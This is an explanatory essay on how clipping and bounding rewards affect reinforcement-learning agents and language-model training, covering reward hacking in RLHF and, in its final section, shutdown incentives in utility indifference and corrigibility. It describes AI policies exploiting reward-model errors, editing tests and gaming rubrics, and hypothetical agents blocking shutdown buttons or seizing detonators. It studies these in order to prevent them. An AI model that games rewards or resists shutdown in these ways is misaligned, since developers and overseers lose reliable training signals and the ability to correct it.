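In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the *Rényi divergence*, which has an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL, and higher orders penalise large probability ratios more heavily. They prove that limiting the divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward, if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t². Wealth, which Kwa and colleagues' post gives as an example of a heavy-tailed reward, follows a power law.

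Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they artificially made the tails heavier. They raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on these scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. However, every run used the same penalty coefficient. Because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, the higher orders also penalised the same change more strongly, so a larger coefficient might have helped KL too.

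In another experiment, the policy produced the extreme scores itself by searching for token sequences, including nonsense, that a reward model overrates. Under a KL penalty, the targeted model's score kept rising while a separate model's score rose and then fell. Orders 2 and 4 prevented that fall and reduced the number of extreme scores. The attack passed raw token numbers to the reward model without the prompt, which ordinary training does not do. The experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit large errors in a reward model, but not that it would do so in a normal training run.

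## Clipped rewards and shaping bonuses in games and robot control

Bounding the reward itself also removes extreme scores. Some language model developers do this to limit reward hacking, but designers of game-playing agents clipped rewards years earlier to keep training stable.

DQN (deep Q-network), a DeepMind agent from 2015, learned dozens of Atari games with a single set of training settings. It estimates the *value* of each action, the total reward likely to follow it, with later rewards counting for less. Larger rewards produce larger updates to these estimates, so a step size that suits one game may be useless in another. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DQN therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

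### From total score to number of scoring events

In most Atari games, the rewards are larger than 1, so clipping reduces them to 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the agent then maximises how often it scores instead of how much. They give the value of a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man as 25 points. Eating ten pellets earns 250 points, while eating two pellets and a 1,600-point ghost earns 1,650. After clipping, the ten pellets are worth 10 and the two pellets and ghost are worth 3.

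A method called Pop-Art replaced the clip. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values the network is learning to predict. The network predicts a normalised value, and the agent converts it back to the original scale before comparing actions. Whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that the converted predictions stay the same.

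In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping made ghosts worth no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. Its median gain in score, measured relative to human play, was only 0.4 per cent, but very large gains in a few games, including Centipede and Gopher, raised the mean to 34 per cent. Its scores were substantially worse in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

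In Time Pilot, clipping the reward led to a better score. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame short-sightedness, since both agents effectively considered only the next dozen or so seconds. Clipping shrank a large, immediate reward that a short-sighted agent would otherwise have pursued.

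Later experiments also gave mixed results. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), Hessel, Soyer and colleagues trained a single IMPALA agent on all 57 games at once. The table gives the agent's median score on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7 | 0.3 |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7 | 107.0 |

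Without clipping or Pop-Art, the agent learned nothing on at least half the games. With Pop-Art, clipping made little difference to the median, although results on individual games may have changed a lot.

In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019), clipping beat Pop-Art on Atari overall, although the clipped agent got stuck in poor strategies on some games, including Centipede. The researchers suggest that counting scoring events may be a good heuristic for Atari, apart from clipping's effect on the size of updates. On 28 simulated control tasks, a fully adaptive agent that included Pop-Art did much better than an agent with the usual Atari settings. That result is little evidence of how clipping changes an agent's goal, because the rewards in those tasks already lay between 0 and 1, so clipping did not change them.

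### What clipping does to penalties

Under the same clip, a disaster brings no larger penalty than a minor slip. Suppose an agent can take two routes, one with a risk of a minor slip and the other with a smaller risk of a disaster.

| Route | Risk per trip | True expected cost | Expected cost after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% chance of losing 1 point | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1% chance of losing 1,000 points | 10 | 0.01 |

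Route B is 100 times worse than route A, but after clipping it looks ten times better. More experience doesn't correct this, because the agent never learns that the disaster's penalty is 1,000. A planner that knows the clipped reward perfectly would also choose B.

Clipping the total reward can cancel a penalty altogether. Suppose the reward for each step is capped at 1. A step that earns 5 points for progress and loses 3 for damage totals 2, which is clipped to 1. The same step without the damage earns 5, which is also clipped to 1, so the agent has no reason to avoid the damage.

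DQN's designers also clipped the network's prediction errors to between −1 and 1, which would make the agent greatly underestimate the disaster even if the rewards were not clipped. Suppose the agent is learning the value of a single trip on route B. In 99 trips out of 100, the outcome is 0, so an estimate of v gives an error of −v. In the other trip, the error is close to −1,000 but is clipped to −1. The average update is zero when 0.99 × (−v) = 0.01, so the estimate settles at about −0.01 instead of −10. A designer who wants large losses to count in full therefore has to deal with both clips. Van Hasselt and colleagues removed both in their tests of Pop-Art.

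Pop-Art limits the size of updates differently. Its Atari setting keeps every normalised target between −100 and 100. If every earlier target was 0, a first loss of 1,000 and a first loss of a million both give a normalised target of about −100. GRPO's normalisation has the same effect but discards the scale. Pop-Art stores the scale in the running standard deviation and uses it to convert predictions back to the original scale, so the agent can still learn that one loss is 1,000 times worse than the other. However, small rewards have less influence for a while after a very large reward or loss. A first loss of 1,000 raises the standard deviation to about 10, so a reward of 1 shifts the normalised target by only 0.1.

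None of these Atari experiments measured rare, large losses separately, so the two-route example shows how clipping changes the objective, not how a trained agent behaved. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) notes that clipping can make the best behaviour in the original problem impossible to learn. One agent in the paper learned values for both clipped and unclipped rewards, with several discount rates for each. Before each episode, it chose the set of values most likely to lead to a high unclipped score, so it could use the simpler clipped objective where that helped.

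### Shaping rewards and potentials

Clipping can also damage a *shaping reward*, a bonus that designers add for intermediate progress, such as each step toward a goal. The bonus is meant to speed up learning, since an agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before finding it. However, the agent may collect the bonus repeatedly and never finish the task.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of seminar slides, gives a small example. An agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. With no discounting and no time limit, the agent can earn more by repeating this forever than by going to the goal.

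The standard solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which the agent scales down rewards for each step of delay. With no discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is simply the change in potential. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 would give 3 points for each move forward and take 3 away for each move back. A round trip then costs 2 points, the same as with no bonus at all.

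The bonuses along any path add up to the final potential minus the initial one, because the potentials in between cancel. Around a loop they add up to zero. With discounting, the bonus changes the value of every action in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. The best policy is therefore unchanged, and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that a bonus which is not a difference of potentials can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace several well-known faults in shaping rewards to such bonuses.

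### A clipped potential

Clipping can make a safe bonus unsafe. In a hypothetical example, an agent moves through a loop of four states with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, then returns to the first. Rewards are not discounted, and the designer clips each bonus to between −1 and 1.

| Move | Change in potential | Clipped bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 to 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 to 3 | +1 | +1 |
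| 3 to 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Whole loop | 0 | +2 |

Each lap now earns 2 points, so the agent gains by circling unless each move carries a penalty of at least half a point. Discounting doesn't prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the bonus formula above, an agent that starts at potential 0 and circles forever earns a discounted total of about 49 points, compared with exactly 0 without the clip. If the designer also clipped the reward for reaching the goal to 1, the agent would earn far more by circling than by going to the goal.

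The problem arises because the agent makes progress in small steps and loses it in one large step. If it went in the opposite direction, it would gain 3 points at once, clipped to 1, and then lose 1 point on each of three moves, for a net loss of 2 points per lap. A robot that climbs a staircase slowly and then jumps off the top would benefit from clipping in the same way as the agent in the table.

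Clipping does no harm if every step changes the potential by the same amount. One of Ng and colleagues' test problems is a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Their potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so each step changes it by 1.25. A clip at 1 would reduce gains and losses equally, so they would still cancel around a loop.

A designer who needs bonuses between −1 and 1 can scale the potential instead of clipping the bonus. Dividing the potentials in the table by 3 gives bonuses of one-third, one-third, one-third and −1, which still add up to zero, so circling earns no net bonus. The smaller bonus for progress may slow learning.

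### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they gave it a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and that the reward function rewarded this.

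If the goal is far away, a lap of such a circle takes the bicycle 40 to 100 metres towards the goal and the same distance back. The agent received a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it.

Randløv and Alstrøm left out the penalty for retreat, which has the same effect as taking a potential-based bonus and clipping its negative values to zero. Although they didn't clip anything, their bicycle experiment shows that a learner can find and exploit this kind of imbalance by trial and error. The imbalance in the clipped loop is smaller because the agent still loses 1 point on the way back, but circling also gains points overall there, for the same reason.

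### A capped speed penalty that helped

*Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (Zhang, Wang and Gao, September 2026) reports that capping a penalty made training work much better. The researchers used PPO to train simulated robots to reach a target position and stay there. One was the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at only one joint, which had to swing up and balance upright. Another was a Franka arm with seven joints.

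The reward had one part for position and one for speed. The speed penalty was β times the sum of the squared joint speeds, and in some runs that sum was capped at 4. The table shows one run of each kind, with β set to 1 whenever there was a penalty. The third column gives the longest uninterrupted time the robot stayed at its target, averaged over many starting positions. The last column gives the average squared error of the *critic*, the network that predicts future reward during training.

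| Robot | Speed penalty | Time held at target (seconds) | Critic's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | None | 6.87 | 320 |
| Pendubot | Uncapped | 0.018 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | Capped at 4 | 5.72 | 1,040 |
| Franka | None | 14.58 | 0.5 |
| Franka | Uncapped | 0.008 | 1,090 |
| Franka | Capped at 4 | 9.46 | 149 |

With the uncapped penalty, both robots failed almost completely. Capping it restored most of the performance, and sweeps over five random seeds showed the same pattern. Removing the penalty worked even better.

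Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure largely to rare moments when joints move very fast. If a joint moves ten times as fast, its penalty is 100 times as large. If the critic fails to predict that penalty, the squared error is 10,000 times as large, so a few such samples can dominate its training. PPO uses the critic to calculate advantages, so an inaccurate critic leads to poor policy updates.

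Without a cap, the penalty can also outweigh the reward for getting upright. The Pendubot's position reward is −11 per step when it hangs straight down and +1 when it is upright, a difference of 12. The Pendubot has to move quickly to get upright. If both joints turn at 5 radians per second during the swing, the uncapped penalty is 50 per step, while the capped one is 4, which is less than the difference in position reward.

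### Why the flat region did no harm

In the min(2x, 10) example, the agent kept gaining from bad behaviour after the penalty stopped growing. The robots gained nothing from speed itself and earned more only by being closer to the target. Zhang and colleagues left that part of the reward unclipped.

A robot also learns to brake from the position reward. Two actions from the same position get the same immediate position reward, but if one slows the robot down near the target, the robot will be closer to the target over the next few steps, so that action has a higher advantage. This works only if the policy can observe speed. With no speed penalty, robots on seven tasks reached the target state in 87 to 100 per cent of trials, and success in every task required moving slowly. The penalty was therefore not needed in these tasks, and little was lost when it stopped growing.

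The flat region was also far from the behaviour the designers wanted. If the Pendubot's two joints turned equally fast, the penalty reached its cap when each turned at about 1.4 radians per second, whereas success required each joint to turn at less than 0.5. Near the target, the penalty still fell as the robot slowed, reaching its minimum when the robot was still.

Another experiment in the study suggests that a cap could be harmful when the task reward does not discourage unwanted movement. Zhang and colleagues changed the Franka arm's reward to specify only the position and orientation of the hand. A seven-jointed arm can hold its hand still while its elbow keeps moving, so the position reward no longer discouraged that movement. With no speed penalty, the arm stayed within the speed limit only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when the reward specified the position of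 every joint. A small penalty, with β at 0.001, raised this to 78 per cent.

Here the speed penalty was the only part of the reward that discouraged the elbow from moving. With a cap of 4, the penalty would stop increasing once the combined joint speed passed 2 radians per second, so slowing down slightly would not reduce the penalty if the arm stayed above that speed. Zhang and colleagues tested the cap only with the complete target, so it is unknown whether an arm would get stuck above that speed.

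They also measured whether the robots reached their targets and stayed there, not their speed along the way. The cap is a poor choice if a designer penalises speed to prevent injuries, because the arm receives the same penalty at 2 radians per second as at 20. A hard speed limit in the arm's controller would be safer.

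## Bounded rewards as a defence against reward hacking

A cap on a speed penalty limits a correction. Many language-model developers instead bound the incentive, the score that the policy is trained to raise. This can help prevent reward hacking, because where the score flattens out, the policy gains little or nothing by trying to raise it further.

### Why very high scores are often errors

A learned *reward model* is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of the next word. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, if two answers to a prompt score r and r′, the judge prefers the first with probability

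σ(r − r′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r′))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A lead of 1 point gives an answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 10 gives it a 99.995 per cent chance. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained reward models that picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. When a model is wrong that often, a 10-point lead is unlikely to be accurate.

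Optimisation makes this worse because it searches for high scores, whether they come from quality or grading error. If quality and grading error are independent, normal and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average can be expected to get 2 of those points from error. When a user asked one policy to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it praised the beaches and spas at length and never made the comparison. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

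*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much it matters when a reward model misranks the best answers. With a KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If rewards are percentiles from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the policy draws 99 per cent of its answers from the half that the reward model ranks higher. When the ranking is correct, the policy's answer beats a random reference answer 90 per cent of the time. This falls to 89.8 per cent if the ranking is reversed within the worse half, and to 60 per cent if it is reversed within the better half.

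A ceiling at the median would give every answer in the better half the same reward. With a very weak KL penalty, the policy's win rate would approach 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the reward model ranked those answers in reverse and 100 per cent if it ranked them correctly. So a ceiling helps if the reward model ranks good answers worse than chance, and otherwise it discards useful information.

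### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference policy's answer to the same prompt. If there are several reference answers, PAR averages the results. The new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer.

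| Points above the reference | PAR reward | Slope | KL worth accepting for one more point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.009 |

The last column divides the slope by 0.005, Fu and colleagues' default KL coefficient. The raw score would give 200 nats in every row. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, where the slope is steepest, so it learns quickly at first. By 5 points, the slope is about 38 times smaller, while the KL penalty per nat is unchanged.

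The bound also limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. The average PAR reward starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so the KL divergence at the optimum is at most 0.5/β. This limit is 5 nats per answer when β is 0.1 and 100 nats when β is 0.005. An unbounded score sets no such limit, which is how heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty. But 100 nats is a loose limit, since Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned to say nothing when allowed only 20.

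The reference answer matters because only differences between scores are meaningful under Bradley–Terry. If a reward model scored every answer to some prompt around 8, a sigmoid of the raw score would be nearly flat from the start. In the experiments, the version without a reference did much worse, and one reference answer worked about as well as ten.

The case for PAR rests on the experiments, because the supporting theory is weaker. One theorem bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)², but the PPO runs used a discount factor γ of 1, which makes the bound infinite. According to another theorem, the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy gradient among all smooth, increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. That can't be right as stated, because a sigmoid divided by 1,000 also meets those conditions and gives a millionth of the variance.

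### Fixed ceilings and moving ones

The main experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback-Binarized dataset. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with those from the model before reinforcement learning.

Fu and colleagues first tried a plain ceiling on the reward, such as min(r, 5), and found that lowering the ceiling reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. PAR reached about the same proxy reward as the run with the larger coefficient but had a consistently higher win rate. Because the two methods are compared at a similar proxy reward, this is evidence that PAR does more than slow training down.

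The table shows results after one pass through the data. Win rates are AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates against the starting model. MT-Bench scores are for conversations and are out of 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
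| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The clipped reward failed completely because its ceiling moved. If the running mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the ceiling is 3. Once the policy averages 3, the ceiling rises to 4, so the policy is always rewarded for beating its recent average. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum worked much better, but its win rate fell when training continued for a second pass. WARM, which merges several reward models into one, had reached a win rate of 60.7 per cent, but this also fell in the second pass. PAR maintained its win rate. Its lead over the runner-up in the table is 3.8 points, less than the "at least 5" in the paper's abstract.

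### A sigmoid that flattened too late

Fu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right and made three times as steep. Like PAR, it is bounded between 0 and 1, but win rates were lower early in training and reward hacking appeared late.

| Points above the reference | Slope of PAR | Slope of the shifted sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.75 |
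| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0074 |

They blame its weak early gradient and abrupt levelling-off. Their comparison of the reward model's predicted preference with the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 suggests a more specific explanation. The two agreed at first, but the win rate dropped suddenly once the prediction passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. PAR gives a reward of 0.3 for reaching that lead and at most 0.2 more for exceeding it. The shifted sigmoid gives less than 0.01 for reaching it and 0.99 for exceeding it, so it rewards the policy almost entirely for moving through the range where the scores are unreliable.

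If that is right, the maximum reward matters less than the point where the reward flattens. That point depends on the reward model, so a developer can't choose it from the formula alone and needs a better judge than the reward model to find it.

The log-sigmoid reward has a similar problem. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) introduced it to shift effort from answers that already score well to those that score badly. It is the logarithm of σ(r − r_ref), so it can't exceed 0 but has no lower limit. The paper reports fewer extremely high and extremely low scores, and less use of shortcuts that the reward model scores highly. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the log-sigmoid reward led to hacking, though with far less damage than the raw score. Far above its reference point, its slope is almost the same as PAR's, but that point is the 85th percentile of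 the reference answers' scores, about one standard deviation above their mean, so the reward flattens at higher scores than PAR does.

### What moves the policy once the reward is flat

As the reward flattens, the KL penalty becomes relatively stronger and pulls the policy back towards the reference. In practice, this depends on how the algorithm scales its advantages. Suppose four answers lead the reference by 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. Their PAR rewards are between 0.993 and 0.9997, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies these small differences.

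| Points above the reference | Advantage, raw score | Advantage, PAR | Advantage, ceiling at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.34 | −1.64 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.45 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 7 | +0.45 | +0.68 | 0 |
| 8 | +1.34 | +0.91 | 0 |

PAR weakens the push towards the most extreme answer by about a third. The slope in the earlier table fell by more than 97 per cent, but dividing by the standard deviation restores most of it. Fu and colleagues' PPO code also normalises advantages across each batch, which may undo some of the flattening when most answers are near the ceiling.

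A hard ceiling removes the incentive to raise the capped reward further, but any other term in the reward then determines which answers are favoured. The four PAR rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.0025, so a formatting bonus that varied by 0.05 between answers would largely decide which answer had the highest advantage. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that when training on several rewards at once, GRPO tended to optimise those that varied most and ignore those that varied little. In one case, it improved the readability of translations but neglected their consistency with the original. The paper's remedy is to normalise each reward separately before adding them.

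Rewards of 0 or 1 also lose their training signal. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent while Qwen2.5-7B trained on such a reward, and that accuracy levelled off at the same time.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes how GRPO amplifies tiny score differences when training image generators. Under one reward model, the pictures became unnaturally dark as the score rose. The paper's method instead rewards each image with the share of the other images in its group that it beats in pairwise comparisons. This reward is bounded but never saturates, because the images being compared improve along with the policy. Bounding the reward also doesn't shrink the advantages, since four images in a clear order always get advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45, however alike they are. The method helps only if direct comparisons are more reliable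 than separate scores, and the reported reduction in hacking suggests that they are.

### Capped length penalties

Length penalties show how a small, bounded side reward can take over completely. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on GSM8K. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus

λ × min(length / 512, 1)

with length in characters. With λ at 0.3, a correct answer always earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one never earns more than 0, so the penalty looks harmless. In four runs of 40 steps, accuracy fell from about 71.5 per cent to an average of 8.0. With λ at 0.5, the model ended up writing answers of a single token and got none right.

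The problem arises in groups where every answer is wrong. Suppose four of five wrong answers are longer than 512 characters, and so reach the cap, while the fifth is shorter. The short one gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.001. The model learns to give short wrong answers, which produces more groups where every answer is wrong.

Yu found two changes that prevented the collapse. Leaving out groups that tied on correctness, as *DAPO* does, gave an average accuracy of 75.4 per cent. Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, gave 71.8 per cent in a single run. Filtering out ties in total reward instead of correctness doesn't help, because differences in length break the ties. In verl's own DAPO training code, switching the filter from correctness to total reward cut the final accuracy from 76.3 to 16.0 per cent. Rewarding incorrect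 responses for being longer or well formatted caused no collapse in single runs, probably because a long or well-formatted response can still be correct.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the same fault with a different bonus. Agents doing simulated household tasks in text earned 10 for success, plus 0.1 times any improvement in how accurately they predicted their next observation. Because those changes cancel over an episode, the bonus can alter the total reward by at most 0.1. Yet every household run that used the bonus with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. The agents settled into situations they could predict perfectly and almost never finished a task. Cutting the bonus to a tenth of its size didn't help. When the division step was removed from the normalisation, success was 51.6 per cent, about the same as the 49.5 per cent without a bonus. Wang presents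 this as a limit on Fu and colleagues' principle that rewards should be bounded, since a bound on the total reward does not bound the advantages.

Several designs avoid the problem by making the length term flat for wrong answers:

- *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) rewards brevity only in correct answers. Its proof has the advantage growing without limit as two wrong answers approach the same length. For two answers it is in fact always ±1, but that is already a full-sized push for a trivial difference.
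- *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests an earlier formula that gives a correct answer 1 − α × σ(z), where z is its length in standard deviations above the average correct answer. With α at 0.5, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and none earns less than 0.5, while wrong answers earn 0.
- *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the task reward by the length term, so a task reward of 0 stays at 0. Subtracting a penalty lowered task reward at every strength tested, while multiplying kept it rising steadily.

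Capping a bonus can also protect against reward hacking. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), only answers with a positive quality advantage can earn a bonus for brevity, and the bonus stops growing at a chosen degree of shortening. If good answers average 400 tokens and the bonus stops growing at 50 per cent shortening, an answer of 200 tokens gets the full bonus and one of 20 tokens gets no more. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) instead caps a penalty, which grows as an answer's length moves further outside an acceptable range. Once an answer is far enough outside the range to reach the cap, a small correction doesn't reduce its penalty.

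### Rubrics and full marks for bad answers

A bound limits how much reward an error can yield, but it can't help if a bad answer can get the maximum reward as easily as a good one. For example, if a test gives a maximum reward of 1, an agent that edits the test file can still get 1.

Rubric rewards have this weakness to a lesser degree. A judge model checks an answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose naming the right diagnosis carries a weight of 5 and five easier criteria carry 2 each. An answer that misses the diagnosis can still earn 10 out of 15, or 0.67. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes policies that exploit this by meeting easy criteria instead of critical ones. One alternative scores a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them, so meeting the easy ones can't make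 up for missing a critical one.

The standard formula in that paper also clips the reward to between 0 and 1. The upper limit never takes effect, because no answer can earn more than the total positive weight, but the lower limit matters when a rubric includes penalties for bad behaviour. If an answer's penalties already outweigh its points, its reward is 0 and a further violation doesn't lower it.

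Zhang and colleagues kept the bounded rubric reward and tried to make it more accurate for high-scoring answers. They asked a language model to compare excellent answers and add criteria that distinguished them, differences that a reward ceiling would have removed. Training with the refined rubrics raised the win rate from 31.3 to 39.7 per cent on general prompts and from 21.7 to 34.4 per cent on medical prompts. It also reduced over-optimisation in longer runs.

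### Delay or prevention

Without a KL penalty, PAR and the raw score have the same best policy when there is one reference answer, because the sigmoid always rises and the answer with the highest score therefore also has the highest PAR reward. A learner that trained for long enough would reach the same policy, only more slowly. Fu and colleagues write that PAR "delays the onset of reward hacking" and gives developers more time to stop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the stronger claim that hard enough optimisation against an imperfect score inevitably damages real quality, even when the reward is reshaped. It recommends combining reshaped rewards with limits on how far the policy can drift.

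Later runs by Fu and colleagues on the human-preference dataset HH-RLHF fit this view. A2C is an older algorithm related to PPO that has no clip. The table shows approximate win rates at the end of training.

| Algorithm and model | Raw score (%) | PAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, Gemma2-2B | 40 | 74 |
| GRPO, Llama3.1-8B | 52 | 62 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 84 | 81 |

In the Llama run, PAR reduced reward hacking but did not stop it, since the win rate fell as the proxy reward rose both with and without PAR. This would be expected if GRPO's normalisation restores most of the slope that PAR flattens. On Qwen, there was no sustained hacking to prevent, and PAR did slightly worse.

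PAR's clearest successes came with PPO and A2C, which both train a critic. Bounded rewards made the critic's errors smaller and steadier in the PPO runs, much as the cap on the speed penalty did for the Pendubot. So some of PAR's benefit may come from more stable training, and a run whose critic was accurate from the start might gain less.

A developer who relies on a bounded reward to delay reward hacking has to notice when the hacking starts, and a rise in reward from 0.993 to 0.999 gives little warning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, so a small gap is weaker evidence than a large one.

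## Capped compensation for accepting shutdown

An agent that earns reward from a task usually earns less if its operators shut it down or give it a new goal. If it can plan ahead, it has a reason to stop them. *Utility indifference* is a proposal to remove that reason by giving the agent extra reward equal to what it would lose from the change. If this compensation is capped, the agent still has a reason to resist whenever it would lose more than the cap.

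*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces the idea with a person who has a finger on a detonator and is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that would lose by being blown up has a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, seizing them would only complicate its plan. The designers don't need to understand the AI's goals, but they must be able to adjust its utility function, which scores outcomes.

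Armstrong's *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (2017) puts the payment in one line:

payment = V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

R₀ and π₀ are the agent's reward and policy before the change, R₁ and π₁ are those after it, and V is the agent's own estimate of its future reward. Suppose an agent expects 15 points if it carries on and 4 points from a shutdown goal that rewards it for switching off safely. It gets 11 points in compensation for the change, so its total is 15 either way. The compensation combines a bonus of 15, which removes the reason to prevent the change, with a deduction of 4, which removes the reason to cause it.

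Some learners need no compensation. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values each situation by the best action available next, even if the agent takes a different one. If operators interrupt the agent without changing its reward, its estimates stay the same, so the compensation is zero and a cap has no effect. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, attributes this to a Q-learner's inability to represent the possibility of an interruption. A more capable planner could probably represent that possibility.

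### How accurate the payment must be

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues analysed an agent with a shutdown button. They proved that the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if the payoff for shutting down is low enough, and to make a press more likely if that payoff is high enough.

For example, suppose an agent earns 10 points if nobody presses the shutdown button and c points if somebody does, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. The agent can also block the button or make sure it is pressed, but loses 1 point for doing either. It scores 5 + c/2 on average if it leaves the button alone, 9 if it blocks the button, and c − 1 if it causes a press. It therefore leaves the button alone only if c is between 8 and 12. If the agent loses 0.1 points for interfering instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2.

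Soares and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A nearly correct payoff may be enough when manipulation takes a lot of resources, but the payoff has to be more accurate as manipulation takes fewer. A more capable agent will probably find ways to interfere that use fewer resources.

Fixed compensation can also become too low if the agent's prospects improve, for example if it wins a lottery and can now achieve much more by carrying on. Utility indifference therefore recalculates the compensation as the agent's prospects change, so the compensation can grow without limit. Armstrong notes that guaranteeing a finite total would require bounds on all the utility functions and some discounting of later rewards, although the total will often be finite anyway. Designers could also cap the compensation directly, but it would then be too low whenever the agent had the most to lose from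 shutdown.

### The car factory

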